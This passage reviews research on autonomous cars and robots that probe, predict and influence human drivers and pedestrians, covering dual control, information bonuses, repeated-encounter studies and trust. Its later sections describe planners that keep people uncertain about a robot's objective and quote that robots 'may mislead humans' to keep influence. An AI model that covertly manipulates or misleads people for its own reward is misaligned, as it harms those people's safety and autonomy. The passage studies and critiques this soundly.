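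One remedy is to collect data in which the robot's actions don't depend on the driver. In the small study by Sadigh and colleagues, the autonomous cars in the training data followed precomputed routes, so they didn't selectively merge in front of drivers who were already slowing down. The user study changed the robot's reward while the same people drove, so when participants slowed down more in one condition, the robot's behaviour was the likely cause. Doing the same on public roads would mean merging in front of people who have shown no sign of making room, which a safe planner should avoid.

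Designers can also give the predictor more of the cues that people use, such as small changes in speed, although a camera may miss a wave or a glance. A monitor like the one by Tian and colleagues can detect that a particular driver isn't responding, whatever made the forecast wrong. But it can do this only after the car has done something for the driver to respond to, so the car still has to start its merge early and slowly enough to be able to move back.

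## A car that tests a driver's intentions before committing

A car that starts its merge slowly can see how the other driver reacts while it can still move back. Suppose the driver will yield with a probability of 0.5. Merging is worth 10 if the driver yields and −40 if not, and waiting is worth 0. Merging straight away has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so if these are the only options, the car should wait.

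Now suppose the car can also nudge by drifting a little towards the line. The nudge lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals whether the driver will yield. The car can then merge if the driver will yield and wait otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4.

A planner with passive updates won't find this plan, because it assumes while planning that its belief will stay at 0.5. It values "nudge, then merge" at −16 and "nudge, then wait" at −1, so it chooses to wait. If the driver does nothing informative in the meantime, the car keeps waiting. A planner has a reason to nudge only if it takes into account that its belief will change and that it can act on the new belief. Planning this way is called dual control, a term from a 1960 paper by A. A. Feldbaum.

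Real nudges are less reliable. Suppose that 90% of the drivers who would yield slow down after a nudge, and that 10% of the others also slow down, for unrelated reasons. If the driver slows, the probability of yielding rises to 0.9 and merging is worth 5. The driver slows half the time, so the plan is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the probability rises only to 0.8, where merging is worth exactly 0. The car has learned too little to improve its decision, so the plan is worth −1.

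Two of these weaker nudges can still be worthwhile. If the car nudges again only after the driver has slowed once, and the two reactions are independent, a second slowing raises the probability to 94%. The whole plan is worth 0.9. A planner that looks only one nudge ahead would not find this plan.

### A bonus for information

Exact dual control is far too slow for a car, because the planner would have to work out the best action for every belief it might come to hold. One shortcut is to reward the car for learning. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, use this reward:

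reward = H(belief now) − H(belief after the driver's reaction) + λ × driving reward

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two types of driver, it is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one has probability 1. The designers choose λ by experiment, and the driving reward includes avoiding collisions, so the car doesn't seek information regardless of the risk.

The two types are attentive and distracted drivers. To represent a distracted driver, Sadigh and colleagues took the reward learned for an ordinary driver and reduced its weight on avoiding collisions. For each candidate plan, the planner uses the nested optimisation from the merging study to predict how each type would respond. It gives the largest bonus to plans that would make the two types behave very differently.

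The researchers tested the car in three situations. It nudged into the other driver's lane on a highway, braked slightly when the driver was behind it, and inched forward at an intersection. A passive version stayed in its lane, kept a steady speed or waited instead. In simulation, the passive version sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both versions of the car, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive participants and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's for both groups. When participants were distracted, the car also changed its behaviour as it learned, moving back into its own lane, braking less, or backing away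 from the intersection.

The test statistics are very large for eight people (F = 3,080 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers), presumably because each run contributed many time steps. These statistics don't show how well the method would work for other people. The participants were also clearly either attentive or distracted, which made the car's task easier than it would be with someone who occasionally glances at a phone.

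Knowing that a driver is attentive isn't enough to decide whether to merge. Sadigh and colleagues note that an attentive driver may slow down if timid or speed up if aggressive, and that estimating the driver's state isn't the end goal. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that active information gathering improved the car's efficiency as well as its estimates.

A bonus can also reward the car for learning something useless. In the example with 80% and 20%, a single nudge reduces the entropy by 0.28 bits. If the designers set the bonus at 4 points per bit, the bonus adds 1.1 points and the nudge itself subtracts 1, so the car nudges even though neither reaction makes merging better than waiting. A more detailed model creates more opportunities for this. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) adds a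 bonus for reducing uncertainty about both what a driver intends and which of several ways of moving the driver will use to do it. If the car is going to wait anyway, it may not need to know exactly how a driver would slow down.

### Carrying the belief through a tree

The nudge in the first example was worth 4 without any bonus. Its value came from the better decision that followed. A planner can calculate this by carrying the belief forward as part of the state:

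V(state, belief) = best over actions of [immediate reward + expected V(next state, next belief)]

The car's action affects the driver's response, which in turn determines the next belief, so information has value in the formula exactly to the extent that it improves later decisions. Hu and Fisac approximate the formula with a scenario tree. They call the approach implicit dual control because the planner has no separate reward for learning.

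Each node in the tree contains the positions of the vehicles, the robot's belief about the driver and a sampled possibility for how the driver will act. The planner uses Bayes' rule to update the belief at each following node. In the nudge example, the first node has a belief of 0.5 and leads to two branches. The car can merge on the branch where the driver slows and wait on the branch where the driver doesn't. The optimiser chooses the actions on all the branches together, and if it changes the nudge, the beliefs at later nodes change too.

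A tree with three branches at each of six steps would end in 729 scenarios, so Hu and Fisac stop branching early. In an illustration with two "dual control" steps and four "exploitation" steps, three branches at each dual control step would give nine scenarios. The planner makes a separate plan for each scenario over the remaining four steps, but assumes it will learn nothing more from the driver. Hu and Fisac also approximate the driver's likely actions with a normal distribution, so that the planner can update its belief about the driver with a formula.

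In their highway simulation, the driver has an unknown degree of distraction and may prefer either lane. The driver's preference can also change. Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others that updated their beliefs in the same way, so only the planning differed:

| Planner | Time per plan, one person | Time per plan, three people |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with belief updates (implicit dual control) | 0.478 s | 4.03 s |
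| Planner with an information bonus (explicit dual control) | 0.481 s | 4.17 s |
| Tree without belief updates | 0.184 s | 1.37 s |
| Single best guess about the driver | 0.333 s | 0.775 s |
| Game based on the driver's inferred strategy | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

They ran each version of each planner 100 times, with different settings for caution. The implicit planner collided in fewer than 15% of runs even at its least cautious setting. The planner with the bonus could also achieve a low collision rate, but its driving cost was consistently higher.

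In one run, the implicit planner approached the other car along the middle of the road, where the robot could still go either way and the driver's reaction would reveal which lane the driver preferred. After 6 seconds the driver's preference changed, and the robot swerved right and avoided a crash. All three passive planners crashed. The planner with the bonus learned about the driver early but didn't find the quicker way past. In another run, the game-based planner stayed behind the driver for the full 10 seconds, although the driver was willing to make room.

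A collision rate just under 15% would be unacceptable on a road, though these tests were deliberately hard. They also gave the planners one advantage, because the simulated drivers came from the same kind of game that the planners used to predict them. The implicit planner was also too slow to run in real time. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, but the planner took more than twice that long per step with one person and about 20 times that long with three. Hu and Fisac ran it in MATLAB on a desktop computer, so faster code would help, but the number of scenarios would still grow exponentially with the number of people.

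### Probing less as the car learns

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, return to an explicit bonus but make it shrink as the car learns. Their planner estimates one number describing the driver, ranging from cooperative to aggressive, and calculates its clarity:

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate)

The planner adds a penalty of λ × (1 − clarity), averaged over the coming steps. It also increases the required safety margin by κ × variance, where κ is a constant. If λ is 4 and κ is 2 metres, a variance of 1 gives a penalty of 2 and an extra margin of 2 metres. At a variance of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.2 and the extra margin is 10 centimetres. The car therefore probes from a distance at first and drives more directly later, without a rule for when to switch.

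Wang and colleagues prove that the planner never gives up more driving performance for information than λ × (1 − clarity), plus any error in solving the optimisation. This limit holds because λ × (1 − clarity) is the whole penalty, and the most the car can gain from learning is to remove it.

They ran each of five planners 500 times per scenario, in steps of 0.1 seconds:

| Planner | Merge: success / collisions | Merge: solver time | Intersection: success / collisions | Intersection: solver time |
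|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based | 94.6% / 1.2% | 0.32 s | 93.2% / 1.4% | 0.65 s |
| Dual control with random candidate plans | 92.6% / 1.4% | 0.08 s | 91.6% / 1.6% | 0.26 s |
| Implicit dual control, after Hu and Fisac | 91.4% / 1.6% | 0.82 s | 90.4% / 1.6% | 2.12 s |
| Information bonus with fixed safety limits, after Sadigh's team | 86.6% / 3.0% | 1.24 s | 84.4% / 3.2% | 1.35 s |
| Risk-aware, with no model of driver type | 85.6% / 3.2% | 0.54 s | 82.6% / 3.8% | 0.49 s |

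The collision rates of the top three planners differ by only one or two runs in 500, so they don't show which is safest. The advantage over the last two planners is larger. But the re-implemented bonus planner used about a tenth as much control effort as the clarity-based one when merging, and its average clarity hardly varied between runs. This suggests that it barely probed, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the original method.

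In a separate set of 2,880 runs, Wang and colleagues removed parts of their planner. With a fixed safety margin and no adjustment for clarity, the car had its lowest collision rate, 0.5% of runs, but trips averaged 7.9 seconds. With probing but no adaptive margin, it collided in 2.1% of runs and trips averaged 6.2 seconds. With the full planner, it collided in 0.9% of runs and trips averaged 5.6 seconds.

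A serious weakness is that clarity can rise even when the model of the driver is wrong. The planner tracks the driver with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. The filter's variance falls when the model implies that the measurements should be informative, whether or not they match its predictions. If no value of the number could explain the driver's behaviour, the variance and the safety margin can still shrink. The drone's planner, by contrast, lowered its confidence when a pedestrian's steps didn't fit its model. Wang and colleagues assume that the variance accurately reflects the error and that the driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter. They tested the planner only with one simulated driver at a time.

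### Learning about a driver or influencing one

Mustafa and colleagues argue that earlier dual control planners rely on driver models too simple to capture real traffic. Their planner forecasts drivers' reactions with a neural network, without an explicit belief about driver types or a bonus for gaining information. Assertive plans score well when the network predicts one clear reaction to them, because the estimated risk of collision is then lower.

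They describe this as active probing, and forecasts that accounted for the car's plan did settle on "yield" or "proceed" faster. But each candidate plan is a fixed sequence of movements, with no branch for what the car will do if the driver refuses. In the nudge example, such a planner would still value "nudge, then merge" at −16, unless it predicted that the nudge would make the driver more likely to yield. Its assertiveness therefore seems to come mainly from the influence it expects to have on the driver. The car still learns from the driver's reaction when it replans, but it didn't choose the plan for that reason.

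A robot working beside someone may have the simpler option of asking a question. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that plans jointly with a person and can ask about what it doesn't know, and compares it with one robot that never asks and another that asks about every uncertainty. Questions interrupt people, so the same calculation applies to them as to a nudge, and a question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change the plan.

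### What a probe does to the driver

The example assumed that a nudge reveals what a driver would have done anyway. Sadigh and colleagues warn that it may not, since a defensive driver could become more aggressive when probed. They assumed that the driver's state stays fixed, and they didn't test whether people would accept being probed.

Even a modest reaction of this kind can remove the benefit. Suppose half of all drivers slow down after a nudge, but a fraction *r* of those then become annoyed and close the gap as the car moves across. The plan is now worth

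0.5 × (10 × (1 − *r*) − 40 × *r*) − 1 = 4 − 25*r*

which is zero when *r* is 16%. The car would be better off waiting if more than about one in six of the drivers who slowed changed their minds. A planner that treats the first reaction as proof of the driver's type would not expect this.

The loss of 1 also counts only what the car itself loses. When a car brakes to find out whether the driver behind is paying attention, that driver bears much of the risk, and a distracted driver is least able to respond. The car in the experiment braked less once it had detected distraction, but it had to start braking to detect it. Designers could add penalties to the car's reward for the other driver's lost time, discomfort and danger, which would make some probes no longer worthwhile.

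Drivers also learn about the car when it probes them. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) treats a lane change as two-way communication in which the car infers the driver's preferences while the driver forms beliefs about the car. It draws on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about how one party can shape another's beliefs by choosing what to reveal. A driver may infer from a nudge that the car is about to merge, or from its moving back that it gives way under pressure.

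### When the correct model does worse

For a planner acting alone, free information can't make the expected result worse, because the planner could always ignore it. This isn't guaranteed in a leader-follower game, where the follower responds to what it expects the leader to do. If the leader updates its model of the follower partway through and replans, it can do worse starting with the correct model than with a wrong one.

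A plan is time-inconsistent if the player who made it would later want to change it even though nothing unexpected has happened. This is easiest to see with open-loop strategies, in which the leader announces a complete list of actions and the follower responds to the whole list. Suppose a car plans to push in hard at the end of a merge, because a driver who expects this will slow down beforehand. Once the driver has slowed, the car no longer needs to push in hard, and merging gently is now the better choice.

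A small numerical game shows the effect on costs. Two players want to keep an error *x* close to zero, and it grows by 70% at each step unless they act:

next *x* = 1.7*x* + 1.4 × leader's action + 0.5 × follower's action

The error starts at 7.6 and the game lasts five steps. The leader's cost adds up 16*x*² and 17 times its squared action, and the follower's adds up 7*x*² and 19 times its squared action. A leader with the wrong model assumes the follower's weights are 8 and 9, so it expects someone who minds effort much less.

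With the correct model, the leader's first action is −4.6 and the follower's is −7.5. With the wrong model, the leader expects more help and begins with only −2.3. The real follower sees that the leader plans to do little and responds with −13.4. After three steps, the leader can make a new plan for the last two steps.

| Leader's model | Leader's cost if it keeps its first plan | Leader's cost if it plans again after three steps |
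|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | about 1,650 | about 1,490 |
| Wrong throughout | about 1,900 | about 1,390 |

The correct model gives the lower cost if the leader carries out its original plan, as the theory of these games requires. But the leader replans, so that result no longer applies. The wrong model led to a plan that made the follower work hard early, and replanning then let the leader avoid the high-cost ending. If the leader that starts with the wrong model learns the correct one after three steps, its cost falls slightly further, to about 1,380.

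Feedback strategies avoid time inconsistency. Each player has a rule that gives an action for every possible state, and the leader calculates its rules backwards from the last step. At each step it chooses the best rule given the ones that come later, so if it repeats the calculation halfway through the game, it gets the same rules for the remaining steps.

A wrong model can still outperform the true one because choosing the best rule at each step doesn't always produce the best set of rules overall. A car might gain by committing to block any driver who refuses to yield, because more drivers would then yield. But once a driver has refused, blocking is a bad choice, so the backward calculation leaves it out. If some other set of rules would do better against the real follower, one can construct a false model of the follower for which the backward calculation produces those rules. A leader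 that believes this model will do better than one that knows the truth. This proves only that such a model can exist, provided that the leader's hypothesis space is broad enough to include it. If the step-by-step rules are already the best overall set, no false model can improve on the true one.

Simulations suggest that a wrong model only occasionally helps the leader. In sets of 1,000 collision-avoidance games with random starting positions, the follower either tracked the leader, avoided it or ignored it. A wrong model sometimes gave the leader the lowest cost when the follower was tracking or avoiding it, but the correct model consistently did best when the follower ignored it. With open-loop strategies, wrong models did best more often when the update came earlier, while with feedback strategies the timing made no difference. On average, the correct model stayed closest to the lowest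 cost, and wrong models led to much higher costs. A leader that kept switching to the most probable model also did nearly as well as possible.

The result is more of a warning about how designers choose driver models. If they tune a model until the car performs well, they may select a false one whose errors happen to suit the replanning schedule, and its advantage could disappear when the schedule changes. In the open-loop case, the advantage also depends on the follower believing the leader's first plan, and a driver who has seen the car back down before has less reason to believe it. The result is not a reason for a car to avoid learning about drivers, since the car has no way to identify which mistake would help. An open-loop leader with the correct model could also do at least as well as the mistaken one by accounting for its later replanning when it chooses its first plan.

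## Drivers and walkers who meet the same robot many times

People who meet the same robot many times often learn how it behaves. If a self-driving car abandons its merge whenever the other driver speeds up, regular commuters will notice, and some will start speeding up. A model of drivers' responses based on first encounters then becomes wrong, even if it described those encounters well.

### Thirty-six encounters with one car

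Sagheb and colleagues tested how long a car can keep influencing a driver when its model of the driver's responses stays the same. The car planned with a leader-follower game, so it assumed the driver would always make the best reply to its plan. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the participant down and penalised it for collisions. Participants earned points for progressing along the road and lost points for crashing. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

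Forty-five online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got in a fixed time. The table compares the last encounter with the first.

| Setting | Online participants | In-person drivers |
|---|---|---|
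| Highway | Passed more often (Z = −4.583, p < 0.001) | Got further (t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | Passed more often (Z = −3.838, p < 0.001) | Got further (t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248) | Got further (t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001) |
| All three | Passed more often (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001) | Got further (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001) |

The car made people yield at first, but this effect gradually faded. The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Online participants mostly learned to ignore the car, while in-person drivers learned to anticipate and steer around it.

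In-person drivers might also have got further because they were getting better at using the simulator. To control for this, the researchers had them practise on an empty road until they consistently reached expert scores. They could still have improved at driving close to another car, which they hadn't practised. But steering skill can't explain the online result, since those participants only chose from a menu.

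### A response rule that changes with experience

In Sagheb and colleagues' three-layer model, φ is the rule for how a driver's latent strategy *z* responds to the robot, and it can change with experience. For example, after many merges, a driver who used to slow down may start speeding up before the robot car can merge.

This shift matters, for example, with one of their simulated drivers, who normally reacts to the car but takes the initiative if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. The counts below assume that attempted merges also count, that the driver always blocks the merge when taking the initiative, and that nobody crashes. A planner that treats φ as constant predicts that the driver will yield every time, so it always tries to merge. It succeeds in the first four encounters and fails in the next 96. A planner that models how the driver's behaviour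 changes can merge in every second encounter, which never exceeds three in six, and succeed 50 times out of 100.

Earlier planners are simplified versions of this model. In a leader-follower game, *z* is the robot's own plan, which the game assumes the driver knows, and there is no φ to learn. The robot knows its own plan too, so nothing in the model is hidden from it. Other planners learn from data how a person's strategy changes between encounters, but treat the pattern of change as permanent. They also plan as if they will discover everything about the person at the next step, so they have no reason to choose actions that would help them learn about the person.

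Without these simplifications, the planning problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process. The robot can see where both cars are, but has to infer *z* and φ from what the person does. As with exact dual control, there are too many possible futures to evaluate them all. If the planner considers five actions for the car and five reactions from the driver at each step, there are about 95 trillion possible histories after ten steps. Each simulated highway encounter lasted 120 steps, and each driver met the car 100 times. Sagheb and colleagues therefore use a solver that samples some of these histories and estimates the best action from them. They tested the method with only one person at a time, and each additional person would add another *z* and φ.

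In these simulations, the full model slowed drivers more than the leader-follower game did and led to fewer collisions (both p < 0.001). But the planner allowed two values for φ, reacting to the car and taking the initiative, and these were exactly the two ways the simulated driver could behave.

### A drone that hides its intentions

Sagheb and colleagues also derived a simpler planner that considers only one change in the person's belief and runs in real time. Here φ is what the person believes about the robot's objective, and the planner maximises:

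task reward + λ × H(person's next belief about the robot's objective)

H is entropy, as in the bonus for the car that probed drivers, and λ is its weight. This bonus rewards the robot for making the person more uncertain about the robot, whereas the car was rewarded for becoming less uncertain about the driver. The entropy is 0.47 bits if the person is 90% sure that the robot will give way, and 1 bit at even odds.

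A test of this planner used a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of someone fetching blocks to build a tower. A drone using the leader-follower game always backed off when the person came within a certain distance. The new planner randomly backed off earlier or later, so people couldn't tell how close they could come before it gave way.

Eleven people met each drone 25 times. The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time reversing to let people through than the unpredictable drone did (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), although the test treats repeated encounters with the same few people as independent. The leader-follower drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that it lost influence over time is therefore weaker than the evidence that people gave way more often to the unpredictable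 drone.

### Sixty encounters with each of three cars

In their largest in-person study, Sagheb and colleagues had 20 people drive in a simulator with three versions of an autonomous car. One used the leader-follower game, another used the same game but added random noise to the car's actions, and the third used the full three-layer model. Each participant had 180 encounters, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

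| Measure | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's progress | Lowest with the full model (p < 0.001 against each) | Lowest with the full model (p < 0.001 against each) |
| Collisions | Similar with the full model and with noise (p = 0.87) | Fewest with the full model (p < 0.001 against each) |

Participants rated the full-model car as harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) or the noisy one (p < 0.001). They also felt they had to change their own driving more. Random noise evidently didn't make the car hard to anticipate, since drivers could still recognise the underlying manoeuvre.

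The researchers conclude that only the full model maintained its influence, and their example trajectories fit this. But the statistical tests they report compare averages over all encounters, so they don't directly show how quickly each car's influence faded.

"Influence" here means only slowing the participant down. As in the first study, the car's reward was higher when the participant drove more slowly and didn't include the car's own progress, while participants scored more for getting further. The study shows that the planner could keep influencing drivers against their own goals, which is harder than keeping their cooperation, but it doesn't show that traffic as a whole moved better.

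### The cost in trust

A later study by an overlapping team measured what this influence costs. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, use a planner that tracks how strongly the driver believes the car will yield, from φ = 0 (it won't) to φ = 1 (it will). The planner can minimise either of two costs:

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

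Here H is the entropy of the driver's belief. If the driver thinks the car is equally likely to yield or not, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is about 0.93. If the driver is 90% sure that the car will yield, the costs are about 0.39 and 0.20. Minimising the influence cost therefore keeps drivers uncertain, while minimising the trust cost makes the car predictable and accommodating. An adaptive version switches to minimising the influence cost when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when φ rises above 0.7, and switches back when neither condition holds.

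Thirty people each drove through 20 merges with each version. The trust version let participants get furthest, and they got further over time as they learned that it would yield. The adaptive version held them back significantly more than the trust version did (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence version (p = 0.811). Participants then rated the cars from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Trust version | Adaptive version | Influence version |
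|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt comfortable" | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| "Tense or uneasy" | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | 5 | 3 | 2 |

People trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the influence car (p = 0.0128), but its median trust rating of 3 is still low. They also found the adaptive car harder to anticipate than the trust version, with medians of 4 and 6.

The study supports the earlier finding that drivers exploit a car that predictably yields. It doesn't show that a car has to be unpredictable to prevent this, because the trust version was both more predictable and more willing to give way. Mun and colleagues tried to separate these two factors by simulating a predictable but assertive car. It was no better than the trust version at preventing exploitation, so they concluded that predictability was the cause. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become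 cautious when uncertain and aggressive after being fairly certain for a while. The result mostly reflects that rule, and they didn't test the predictable, assertive car with people.

The adaptive planner also controlled a real car, which merged in front of a human driver in ten repeated encounters. This test shows that the planner is fast enough to use, but not how drivers in general would respond.

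### Predictable cars that people don't exploit

An older experiment suggests that a car can discourage exploitation by following a rule that people understand. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 55 people played an online game in which each participant and an autonomous car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The vehicle nearer the bridge had the right of way, but a participant could force the car to back off by driving onto the bridge anyway. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took.

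For 18 participants, the car always backed off. For the other 37, it sounded its horn when a participant took the car's turn, then drove slowly across the bridge in the next round so that the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. If the participant respected the right of way in that round, the car returned to normal.

About 15% of participants in each group never took the car's turn. Among those who did, the difference was large:

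| Car's policy | Did it once | Did it again |
|---|---|---|
| Always backed off | 0 | 16 |
| Retaliated in the next round | 14 | 17 |

The difference was significant (p = 0.0016). Most participants (85%) also considered the retaliating car's behaviour fair, compared with 91% for the car that always backed off. Only 32% of those who met the passive car called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of those who met the retaliating one.

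Cooper and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the horn and the retaliation, but they report that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn. On a real road, the car would have to recognise the driver at their next encounter, and blocking a bridge would also delay everyone behind that driver. Still, these participants changed their behaviour because they could predict what the car would do.

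Another approach is to make the rule partly random but public. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) say that relying on unpredictability can be criticised as strategic dishonesty. Their car commits in advance to how often it will nudge forward when it intends to go and when it intends to stop. Drivers know these probabilities and use them to interpret each nudge.

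Suppose the car plans to go in 25% of encounters, and a driver takes care only if they think the chance of this is at least 40%. Without a signal, the driver never takes care. If the car nudges only when it plans to go, the driver takes care in 25% of encounters. If it also nudges in half of the encounters in which it plans to stop, it nudges in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of all encounters. The chance that the car will go after a nudge is then 25/62.5 = 40%, which is just enough to make the driver take care every time the car nudges.

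A driver's trust limits how much a signal can change their belief. Peng and colleagues assume that the driver's new belief is a weighted average of their old belief and the belief the signal justifies, with trust θ as the weight on the second. In this example, even a nudge that proved the car would go could raise the driver's estimate only to 25% + 75% × θ. If θ is below 0.2, the estimate stays under 40% and no signal can persuade the driver.

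They tested the method only in simulation, where it eliminated collisions, and assumed that the car already knew each driver's level of trust. Drivers must also know the published probabilities to avoid being misled. In the example, 60% of nudges come from a car that is about to stop, so a driver who takes a nudge to mean "I'm going" will usually be wrong.

### Helping people learn what a robot does

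A robot can also use a model of human learning to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) studied people who control a robot arm with hand gestures. A new user may not realise that the arm drifts to one side, and will keep missing the target until they learn to compensate.

They represent the person's understanding of the arm as a set of numbers, such as the size and direction of this drift. A neural network predicts how those numbers change after each movement the person sees. The researchers can't observe the numbers directly, so they train the network to make the person's recorded commands as probable as possible, assuming that people choose nearly the best commands given what they currently believe. The robot's reward is:

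−(error in the person's understanding)² − (robot's change to the person's command)²

The robot therefore intervenes when this will teach the person something, and intervening is less useful once they understand the arm. Suppose the arm drifts by 3 centimetres per movement, and after each movement a person moves their estimate halfway towards the drift they saw. If they expect no drift at first, their estimates after three movements will be 1.5, 2.25 and about 2.6 centimetres. If the robot exaggerates the first drift to 6 centimetres, the person's estimate reaches 3 after one movement, and the robot can then stop exaggerating. But someone who fully believes what they see will then expect 6 centimetres, so the robot needs a good model of how people learn.

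Tian and colleagues trained the network on 12 people who learned without help, then tested it with another 10. Participants guided the arm around four targets in a diamond pattern. Everyone used both a teaching robot and an ordinary one. The drift was in a different direction for each robot so that participants couldn't reuse what they had learned. They made three attempts of about a minute each with each robot.

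People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot exaggerated the drift early on, after which people followed the diamond more closely. However, participants didn't feel that their performance had improved (p = 0.689) or that they understood the arm better (p = 0.299). The researchers suggest that a few minutes may have been too short for them to notice. The robot blended its own commands with theirs throughout, so the study doesn't show how well people would have controlled the arm alone afterwards.

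### Tracking what people expect from a robot

The planners described so far are designed to change what people believe. *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses those beliefs only to predict where people will walk. Someone meeting a robot for the first time may keep well away from it, then pass closer after seeing that it avoids them. If the robot's human model doesn't change, the robot will keep leaving room for a detour the person no longer makes.

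The model assumes that the person predicts everyone's movements by solving a small game. Each player, including the robot, has a maximum speed and a distance it prefers to keep from others. The solution gives the path the person expects the robot to take and the path the person will probably take in response. After each step, a Kalman filter adjusts the maximum speeds and preferred distances to reduce the difference between these paths and the real ones.

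The filter uses both the robot's real path and the person's, so its estimate of what the person believes about the robot moves towards the truth even if the person has learned nothing. Someone who remains afraid of a harmless robot could therefore be hard for it to model correctly, although its estimate of how much distance they prefer might partly compensate.

Liao and colleagues first tested their predictor on simulated people whose behaviour changed over repeated rounds, for example by walking faster and passing closer. It was more accurate than four standard predictors and was the only one whose errors fell over time. In another test, a robot and a person had to pass through a doorway in each of 15 rounds, while the person changed from cautious to cooperative to aggressive. A robot using a standard predictor, which treats people as if forces pushed them away from obstacles and each other,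 collided with the person in seven rounds. With the new predictor, the robot could recognise when to wait.

Ten people with no experience of the robot then each walked through a real doorway with it 20 times. There were no collisions, and the robot got through faster when a person behaved consistently. One participant always went first after the fifth round, while another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The real test did not compare the method with another predictor, so it shows that the method can follow individual habits but not how much it improves on a simpler one.

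### Minutes, weeks and months

In this research, "long-term" usually means a few dozen encounters in close succession. In the 180-encounter driving study, each encounter began as soon as the last one ended. A commuter would have a day to forget what the car did and would meet many other drivers in between. People may learn more slowly under those conditions, or exploit the car less when they aren't earning points. They might also learn from each other, so that someone meeting the car for the first time already expects it to give way.

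Longer studies are rare. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that there are no large datasets yet that follow drivers as they adapt to autonomous vehicles. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) is longer, with three sessions over three weeks, but it examines how blind people decide how much to leave to a navigation robot, rather than how people compete with a robot for space.

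Repetition doesn't always change people's reactions. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 people walked towards a robot in a corridor, and their average comfort didn't rise over five consecutive trials at the same speed. The robot kept a constant speed, so people may have had little to learn after the first trial.

### Whether robots should influence people like this

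Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots can't avoid influencing people. A car that always yields, or one that keeps merging in front of people, may teach drivers to be aggressive around it, even if nobody intended this. They therefore think it is better to model and control these effects. Their example of good influence is a car that keeps a speeding driver at a safe speed.

This is a strong argument for predicting influence, but it doesn't settle how the robot should use those predictions. Their definition requires only that the person's behaviour changes and the robot's reward increases, whether or not the person benefits. The car in their experiments received a higher reward whenever the participant slowed down, even if the participant was already driving at a reasonable speed. A designer who wanted only to prevent speeding could instead reward the car just for keeping drivers below the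 limit.

The method of influence matters too. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, the earlier version of this work, that "to maintain influence, robots may mislead humans". The drone's planner tried to make people uncertain whether avoiding collisions was one of the drone's goals at all. The planner did penalise collisions, but someone walking past doesn't know that. This uncertainty is worrying, and it could be dangerous if the person misjudges how late the drone will give way.

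A robot can be unpredictable without being dishonest. A football player who chooses at random where to aim a penalty isn't lying to the goalkeeper. A drone could announce that it varies the distance at which it gives way, and people still wouldn't know what it would do next. The charge of dishonesty therefore applies more to hiding the robot's objective than to randomness. But an announcement wouldn't make people comfortable, and the low ratings for the influence version of the merging car suggest that discomfort is a substantial drawback.

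Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest judging such cases by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it causes harm. The drone's reward gave it an incentive to keep people uncertain, and its behaviour did not reveal this. The harm in the experiment was only a short wait, but it could be greater for someone who is frail or in a hurry. The retaliating car on the bridge also had an incentive to change people's behaviour, but its horn made the influence obvious.

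Consent is harder to obtain on a road than in a laboratory. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, asks whether people can give informed consent to social robots that trigger instinctive reactions, for example by hesitating before they move. The owner of an autonomous car can at least read about how it behaves, but the driver in the next lane hasn't agreed to interact with it and could refuse only by avoiding the road.

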